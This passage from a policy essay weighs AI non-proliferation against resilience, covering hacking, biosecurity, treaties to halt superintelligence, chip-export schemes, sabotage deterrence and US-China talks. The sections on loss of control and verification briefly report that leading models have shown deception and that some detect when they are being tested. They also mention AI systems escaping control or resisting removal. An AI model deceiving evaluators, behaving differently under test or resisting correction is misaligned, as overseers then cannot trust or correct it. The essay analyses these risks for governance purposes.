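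One such way is to lower *q*. A thousand holders with a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent each are as dangerous as a hundred with 0.1 per cent each, so defences that make an attack a tenth as likely to succeed reduce the danger as much as removing nine in ten holders.

Nobody has measured *q* for any of these dangers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object that estimates of catastrophic AI risk are based on neither comparable past events nor a precise model, and that they often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust any particular figure. With 1,000 holders, a *q* of 0.001 per cent would give a yearly risk of 1 per cent instead of 63 per cent. But for any *q* above zero, the risk still grows with the number of holders.

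The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A war could drive several governments to desperate measures at once, and one terrorist attack could inspire others. When holders tend to act together, catastrophes cluster in the same years, so the chance of at least one in a given year is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, 1,000 holders run copies of the same AI system, and either all the copies fail or none do. The yearly risk is then 0.1 per cent, but a failure would happen in 1,000 places.

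Holders also differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and the other 990 have none. The total yearly risk is 65 per cent, almost the same as before. Keeping out 500 holders at random would reduce it to about 40 per cent, but keeping out the 10 dangerous ones would eliminate it. Those 10 may be the people most determined to get around the controls.

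### Using the delay

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that governments should use controls to gain time rather than to deny access permanently. Governments can keep track of the few companies able to train the most advanced model of the day, because training it always takes an enormous computing cluster. But a terrorist who wants help with smallpox needs only a model with a fixed level of ability, and such a model becomes cheaper every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

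An *adaptation window* (Toner calls it a buffer) is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, during which people can build defences. Governments can give people more time to do this by delaying the capability's spread, or by forecasting the capability earlier so that work on defences starts sooner.

Suppose officials see a capability coming six months before a company builds it, and open-weight models match it six months afterwards. Defenders then have a year to prepare. If they need 18 months, the public is exposed for six months, and controls that give defenders three more months halve that exposure. If they need five years, the same controls reduce the exposure only from 48 months to 45. If nobody starts work on defences, the controls only postpone the harm. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, give the example of China's "zero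 Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. Too few vulnerable old people had been vaccinated by the time it ended, and a large wave of deaths followed.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protective measures by the stage at which they work. In the case of an attack on a power grid, *avoidance* makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through international agreements to track and prosecute attackers. *Defence* stops the attempt from succeeding, such as by repairing flaws in the grid's software. *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards, as when a hospital has its own generators. Societies have to keep assessing risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues admit that this can be slow. It took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

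Avoidance and defence lower *q*, while remedy can change how harm grows with leakage. If doctors could stop an engineered outbreak after a few hundred deaths, each attack would still be terrible but not catastrophic, and society could survive more leakage.

### Restriction or resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject non-proliferation and invest in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that non-proliferation is impractical because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and criminals can ignore licences. They also think restriction makes societies brittle, because one that relies on keeping a model secret has no other defence once that model is stolen. Just Security reports that at least one group has already gained unauthorised access to Mythos, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic restricted, through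 one of the company's vendors.

They also worry about concentrated power. If only a few companies may build advanced models, many products will depend on the same model and share its flaws, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Windows. Fewer outside researchers could study the models for dangers. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that AI restrictions would have to keep growing, whereas the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years. A government might begin by restricting the release of open-weight models, then license access to closed ones and limit where researchers can work. The United States once treated encryption software as a controlled export and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online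 banking.

Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear model because they see non-proliferation as a kind of export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Chips come closest, but China might in time learn to make equally advanced ones. Horowitz and Kahn would rather learn from the bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. Such standards could make ordinary AI products safer, but a terrorist has no reason to follow them. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, propose restraining what states do with AI when nobody can stop them from getting it, and cite a 2015 pledge by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal trade secrets by hacking. A terrorist would have no reason to follow that kind of agreement either.

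These authors disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Toner favours keeping new frontier models private for some months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls gain time. Toner finds that many supporters of non-proliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. They disagree mainly about what to do if the delay ends before the defences are ready. Some would then tighten the controls, while Kapoor and Narayanan fear that the tightening would never stop.

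Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the US government is bad at all of this. Restricting a few companies is far easier. A government that cannot build defences in time has some reason to restrict access while it tries, although a badly run government may misuse the power to restrict.

### Hacking: finding flaws and fixing them

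Attackers and defenders of computer systems can use the same tools, which favours resilience. For years anyone has been able to download a fuzzer, a program that finds flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no human can match, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

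Mythos was a test of this pattern. By the time Anthropic announced it in April 2026, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave it to 11 founding partners and about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. But the flaws took much longer to fix than to find. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that maintainers had patched only 75 of them by 22 May, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design repairs fast enough. Repairs also need slow testing, because a faulty update can itself cause widespread failures. In 2024 one from the security company CrowdStrike brought down airport systems around the world.

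Repairs have since sped up. By November, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in October alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a matching rate. This suggests that defenders with good engineers are using the time before attackers catch up, though it doesn't show how many repairs have reached hospitals and water companies.

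An article in War on the Rocks replies that even the most aggressive spending on defence would not close the gap in time. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, and the article calls the upper figure optimistic. The lower one may have been optimistic too, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, according to IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. IAPS also cites a British government assessment that AI's hacking capabilities now double every four months instead of every eight. At that pace, a six-month lead means 2.8 times the capability, up from 1.7 times. Faster progress makes early access to frontier models more valuable to defenders, but it also gives them less time before everyone has access to today's best models.

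Two AI models recently solved the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, even though the testers had planted no flaw in it. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. A bank may manage that, but a hospital that can't restart its machines while patients depend on them probably won't. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to decide which organisations need help most, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.

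Restricting access also has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon concede that it delays useful products, makes companies' claims about their models hard to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the restrictions on Mythos are excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. The US government briefly imposed export controls on Mythos and a related model, Fable, then revoked them. OODA Loop's *Why Blocking AI Models Won’t Stop the Cyber Threats They Create* argues that such controls can only be temporary, because other companies soon catch up.

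For most hacking, restricting a model for a few months is worth these drawbacks if defenders get it first and use it to repair their systems. After that, a lot of leakage is tolerable because each extra attacker adds limited harm. An attack that shut down a national power grid for weeks would be closer to the many-holders case, and there the priority should be manual controls and spare equipment that still work when the software fails.

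### Biology: slow defences and physical chokepoints

People can protect software by installing a patch, but defences against a new virus, such as vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and systems for detecting outbreaks, can take years to build up. A delay of a few months therefore helps biological defence much less than it helps software defence, unless the work has already begun.

The evidence that AI helps attackers is also less direct. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this to mean the adaptation window for that capability had already opened. Horowitz and Kahn wrote the same year that it was still uncertain whether such risks were real or hypothetical. Both views are reasonable, because a model can do well on a company's tests without enabling a novice to grow a virus in a real laboratory.

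Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit skill. Attackers can still be stopped at these physical steps even if the model is on every laptop. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus, and governments can track dangerous materials. In their 2025 paper, Narayanan and Kapoor went further and argued that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online. This underrates what a model adds, because a model can suggest why an experiment failed and a web page can't. That help could increase the number of people able to succeed. But the defences Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would work against attackers with or without AI.

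If 1,000 holders of a model each had a 0.1 per cent chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, the yearly risk of at least one attack would be 63 per cent. DNA screening that stopped nine attacks out of ten would cut that risk to 9.5 per cent, as would controls that kept the model from nine out of ten of those holders. Both together would cut it to about 1 per cent. That figure assumes that the two barriers fail independently, and it is too low if the people skilled enough to get the model are also good at evading screening.

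Even restriction and resilience together might leave too much risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, covers dangerous capabilities of every kind, including hacking and manipulation. One assessment in it is that testing models before release and controlling compute would make the worst outcomes less likely, but that considerable risk would remain as models spread. Another is that practical measures could not keep the harm below 100 deaths. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that at least some experts do not expect the two approaches to eliminate the danger.

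### Loss of control: too many developers

A developer could lose control of an AI system without wanting to harm anyone, so keeping models away from terrorists would not prevent this. The risk comes from every developer able to build such a system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that proliferation increases the number of these developers and makes it harder to agree on a pause. Even a model that is harmless in itself can add to the danger if it helps more people do frontier AI research.

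Competition could also make each developer less careful. Suppose the yearly risk per developer is 0.1 per cent when there are 10 of them, but 0.2 per cent when there are 20. Doubling the number of developers then raises the total risk from 1 to nearly 4 per cent.

Toner does not extend the adaptation argument to uncontrollable AI systems, because people have long experience of criminals with new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. Controls on compute are more promising here than against misuse. They can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, though they can't stop someone from running eight in a basement. As long as only such large clusters can produce an uncontrollable system, governments have few sites to watch. Cheaper training would gradually remove this advantage, as it does for misuse.

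Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary caution will keep AI under control, because organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones. They describe deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. By 2025 evaluators had observed some deception in leading models, and testing for it had become standard. This is only mildly reassuring, since the tests can't show how much deception they miss. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that non-proliferation might help contain a superintelligence, and that promoting open models could make one harder to control. Their case against restriction is therefore much weaker for anyone who thinks a superintelligence might arrive soon.

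Loss of control could also happen gradually, as companies and governments hand decisions to AI because it makes them more cheaply. Bernardi and colleagues suggest requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions, protecting whistleblowers and removing AI systems that have done harm. These measures suit a gradual loss of control, because people have time to notice mistakes, but people can't remove a system that can resist them.

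### The price of very low leakage

If a dangerous capability could run on a laptop and the world could tolerate only ten holders of it, governments would have to monitor laptops. Bernardi and colleagues expect that oversight based on a fixed level of capability could eventually extend to individual citizens, which they call impractical and undesirable. Toner says some people concerned with AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance to control dangerous technologies in the long run, and asks those who want only a delay to say so clearly.

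Checking every computer that could run a dangerous model would be intrusive. Suppose there are ten million such computers, and attackers own 100 of them. An automatic check catches 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags one innocent owner in a thousand. It would flag 99 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so roughly 99 per cent of those flagged would have done nothing wrong. The government would also have examined the private activity of all ten million owners, and the same checks would work just as well for finding its critics. An attacker who kept a computer offline might still escape.

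Strict control is much less intrusive while a capability still needs a large data centre, because inspectors can watch a few companies and leave everyone else alone. Once the capability runs on ordinary machines, governments can protect more people and restrict their freedom less by controlling the physical steps that follow its use. For example, a DNA supplier can check an order for smallpox genes without anyone having to read the customer's messages.

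## Proposed international regimes for dangerous AI

Training the most capable AI models still takes large data centres full of specialised chips, and several proposed regimes try to use this dependence while it lasts. The table compares a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, a scheme that supplies advanced chips only to countries with approved AI rules, and a standoff in which rival governments threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects.

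| | Halt treaty | Secure Chips Agreement | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Large training runs and research that improves general AI | Importing advanced chips without certified AI rules | A bid for dominance through AI |
| Chokepoint | AI chips and the plants that make them | Chip exports | Large data centres |
| Who detects violations | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | An international AI agency | Mainly spies |
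| Penalty | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Loss of chip imports | Sabotage, then military strikes |
| Leakage it can survive | Perhaps a few thousand hidden chips, fewer each year | Thousands of chips | No completed secret project |

### A treaty to halt progress

The most detailed proposal is a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think developers are not on course to make a superintelligence safe. Their treaty would ban building one until that changes, which could take decades.

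The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 66 times the upper limit. People can keep using existing models, but cannot train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The treaty's technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

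To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared sites, where inspectors would monitor what the chips do. Plants that make AI chips would have to accept monitoring or stop production. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The next table gives the same calculation for larger hidden clusters, along with their judgement of how easily governments could find each one.

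| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to match GPT-5's training | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 130 years | Allowed without monitoring |
| 100 | 4 months | 21 years | Low |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 2 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 11 weeks | Fairly good |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 8 days | Very good |

The world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, so inspectors could account for 99.99 per cent of them and still miss 2,000. A violator with those 2,000 chips could match GPT-5's training in about a year. That would be a serious breach, but GPT-5 was not a superintelligence, so the treaty could probably survive it at first.

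The draft's compute limits would soon become obsolete if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After four years, 16 unmonitored chips could do in nine days training that would have taken two years at the start. The draft therefore bans research into better general training methods, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits effective, and they are right if progress is as fast as they assume.

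### Checking what researchers do

A research ban is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because ideas aren't physical objects and a few people can work on them in private. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developing about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models from 2024, took less compute than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size.

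Two things make a ban easier to enforce. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so there are also few to watch. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10 per cent would make four years of progress take forty. This is speculative, but a ban could be useful even if some people broke it.

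Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for informants' families.

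Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each member of a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that someone reports it is 87 per cent with 200 staff but only 10 per cent with ten. Replacing researchers with AI systems would therefore remove most of the potential witnesses. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect, and concludes that secret data centres would then be the hardest problem, because a violator would need only chips.

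The most promising ways to monitor companies that declare their work are automatic. One AI system could read a company's code and another could check what its models are being asked to do, and both would alert a human inspector only when something looked wrong. Inspectors could also review every large training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might invent a better method on hidden chips, but it could not use that method on a large declared cluster without revealing it. This check fails if the laboratory has enough hidden chips for the final training run as well.

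Several other mechanisms look weak. Researchers have not shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening staff. Signed statements from employees are easy to collect, but would not stop a highly competent violator. Testing models for unexplained improvements can suggest that someone has broken the rules, but a secret project would not submit its model, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. Locking chips so that they run only approved models resembles the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

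Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. That risk is low for whistleblower rewards and high for monitoring software on researchers' computers.

### Chips in exchange for inspections

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which governments would let AI development continue but make access to chips depend on supervision. An International AI Agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. Exporters would give each chip a unique identity, record who holds it and submit to random audits. Later versions might build checks into the chips themselves.

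The rules the agency certified would apply mainly to training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Companies would report such runs in advance, assess their risks and let outsiders test the models. To catch secret runs, an auditor could send coded questions to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A late answer would suggest the chip was busy with something the company had not reported.

Chip supply is a tighter chokepoint than most nuclear supply. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The scheme could also tolerate more leakage than the halt treaty, because it aims to supervise only the largest training runs. Under the assumptions used in the table of hidden clusters, 1,000 smuggled chips would need more than three years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.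 But the number of chips a country would need to train a model with a given dangerous ability would fall each year, and Belfield says that better algorithms or dispersed training would weaken the case for the scheme.

Losing access to imported chips is a serious penalty for countries that make none of their own, a mild one for China, which makes many, and no penalty for the United States. A country could also import chips, then reject the inspections and keep the chips, although they would go out of date within a few years.

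The Secure Chips Agreement might also look to China like an attempt to preserve an American lead, as the Baruch Plan did to the Soviet Union. Belfield pairs it with a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training, and leaves agreements with adversaries until the project's last phase. The agreement is therefore better suited to supervising countries that depend on American chips than to restraining China.

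### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. They instead expect rival governments to restrain each other with threats. If one state tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, others would disable its project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

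In one proposed regime, a government would first spy on a rival's AI developers. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are hard to prevent, because no one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. They want governments to agree in advance on how these steps escalate and to place large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help governments tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services and avoid sabotaging the wrong ones.

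The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks, because a country can still retaliate after a nuclear attack and so can wait until it is sure it has been attacked, but it must sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, when the evidence is still ambiguous. Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because a company whose training run fails may blame its own engineers. Bombing a data centre destroys chips but not copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere.

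Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage already exists. Yet companies keep building larger data centres with the stated aim of reaching superintelligence, and there is little sign that fear of sabotage slows them down. The threat might be more effective if a government announced exactly what it would attack. But a limit set too low would threaten ordinary business, and with one set too high, a rival could get dangerously close to superintelligence before anyone acted.

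Terrorists and small hostile states are harder to deter, so Hendrycks and colleagues would deny them the technology. Governments would track chips, developers would guard the weights of their most dangerous models, and AI companies would check their customers and train models to refuse harmful requests. Rival powers have a common interest in this, as they did in keeping fissile material from terrorists. These measures would still leave the problem of open-weight models.

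### Koonin's case against controlling development

Koonin (2026), a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Energy Department, argues in *Regulating AI Development* that no regime can control frontier AI development worldwide. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but he thinks controls on development fail because cheating is hard to detect, states have strong reasons to cheat, and AI is too useful to give up.

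Koonin argues that dangerous AI is harder to detect than nuclear weapons, which need enrichment plants and rare materials that inspectors can find. A data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather. Anyone can copy a finished model in seconds, the main methods are public, and a determined actor needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". He places biological weapons between the two, because DNA suppliers can at least screen their orders.

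Belfield, and Scher and colleagues, had already given the main reply to Koonin, which is that a large training run requires a lot of physical infrastructure. By 2030 the largest could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Satellites can see a site that large, and its chips come from very few factories. Koonin is right that someone could run a model, or train a modest one, in a bedroom, but they could not train a frontier model there.

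Koonin has a point that seeing a data centre does not reveal what happens inside it, so inspectors would need to get in. Current training methods need much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could require slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. They could also repeat some of a company's declared work to check that the results match. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure monitoring built into chips is two to five years away, so for now inspectors would have to be there in person. Verifying large sites looks possible if governments admit the inspectors, but it gets harder as training becomes more efficient.

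Koonin argues from self-interest that states tend to keep agreements that require little sacrifice and break those that require a lot, and he cites decades of missed climate targets. This argument does not depend on technology. AI brings military power as well as wealth. He also argues that a treaty would restrain the wrong side, because democracies would comply openly while authoritarian states would comply only when it suited them.

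Scher and colleagues reply that nobody wins a race to superintelligence if the result kills everyone, so leaders who understood this would want to stop. This is persuasive only to leaders who believe it, and one who sees a 10 per cent risk of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of dominance might still gamble, especially if a rival seems likely to gamble first. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that governments would accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. The historian Niall Ferguson, whose work Koonin summarises, draws a more hopeful lesson from the Cold War and wants the United States and China to move quickly to a détente based on AI arms control.

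Koonin's strongest objection to a long halt may be that AI is useful. Doctors, farmers and teachers would all notice if AI stopped improving, whereas few voters miss having a nuclear weapons programme. The halt treaty keeps existing models and permits specialised ones, which reduces the loss but does not remove it. A twenty-year halt would also have to last through five American presidential elections, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after three years.

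Koonin recommends American leadership at the frontier, stronger defences and narrow agreements on uses that bring few benefits. His examples are weapons without meaningful human control, AI-assisted design of biological or chemical weapons, and attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. Such agreements would be easier to sign, but most share the weakness he finds in broader ones, because outsiders cannot tell whether a general-purpose model is designing a poison or a medicine. DNA screening is the exception, since it checks physical orders.

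### If the United States or China cheats

Under the halt treaty, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. Suppose American spies report that China is training a forbidden model in a hidden data centre. China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to send them, but the treaty's Executive Council must agree to that decision, and its first two members, the United States and China, can each block it. Routine monitoring would continue at declared sites, but it would miss the hidden data centre.

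A better rule would make action the default, as the "snapback" clause in the 2015 Iran agreement did. Inspectors would go in unless both countries voted to stop them. The chemical weapons treaty already allows short-notice inspections that the suspect state cannot refuse, although Scher notes that no member has ever requested one.

Punishing violations is harder still. The draft lets any member attack a forbidden project if milder measures have failed, and commits the others not to retaliate against a justified attack. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. A government that bombed a Chinese or American data centre would be relying on a nuclear power to keep its promise not to retaliate.

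A less dangerous penalty is for the other side to resume development. The violator would keep only the lead it had gained before anyone noticed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a violator caught within a few months might gain little. The penalty would be much too weak if AI systems were already improving themselves fast enough for a few months to be decisive. Resuming development would also end the treaty, so the penalty is useful only as a deterrent.

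Governments could instead set up the penalty for a violation in advance. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's declared chips, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Governments could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. These penalties are more credible than an air strike because a government could impose them without starting a war. But China would worry that the United States might switch off its chips during a dispute over Taiwan. None of these measures would affect a hidden cluster.

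The draft treats withdrawal almost as seriously as cheating. Before leaving, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. That would prevent a country from leaving the way North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only if others could make a departing superpower comply. No proposal has a convincing way to force the United States or China to stop developing dangerous AI. At most, a treaty can help each see early that the other has started, and give both more to lose by starting.

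### What the United States and China have agreed

Official talks in 2026 have not produced any limit on AI development. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called for safeguards at a White House summit in September, while President Trump resisted curbs. This does not fit Koonin's picture, in which democracies eagerly restrain themselves and China evades limits, although Xi gave up nothing by calling for safeguards.

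The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account that the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader understanding on AI safety, but no rule that could be checked.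 Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work.

The Shenzhen understanding is thus a rule without any announced means of detecting or punishing a breach. It would also be hard to verify, since an outsider cannot tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or approved it without thought. The incident channel may be more useful, because if an AI system escaped control or attacked foreign computers, a quick explanation could stop the other side from taking it for a deliberate attack. Scher and colleagues recommend similar hotlines as early preparation for a treaty, and think a joint declaration by the two leaders could be the treaty's first stage.

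The two countries are still competing. The United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where their main unresolved issue is tariffs.
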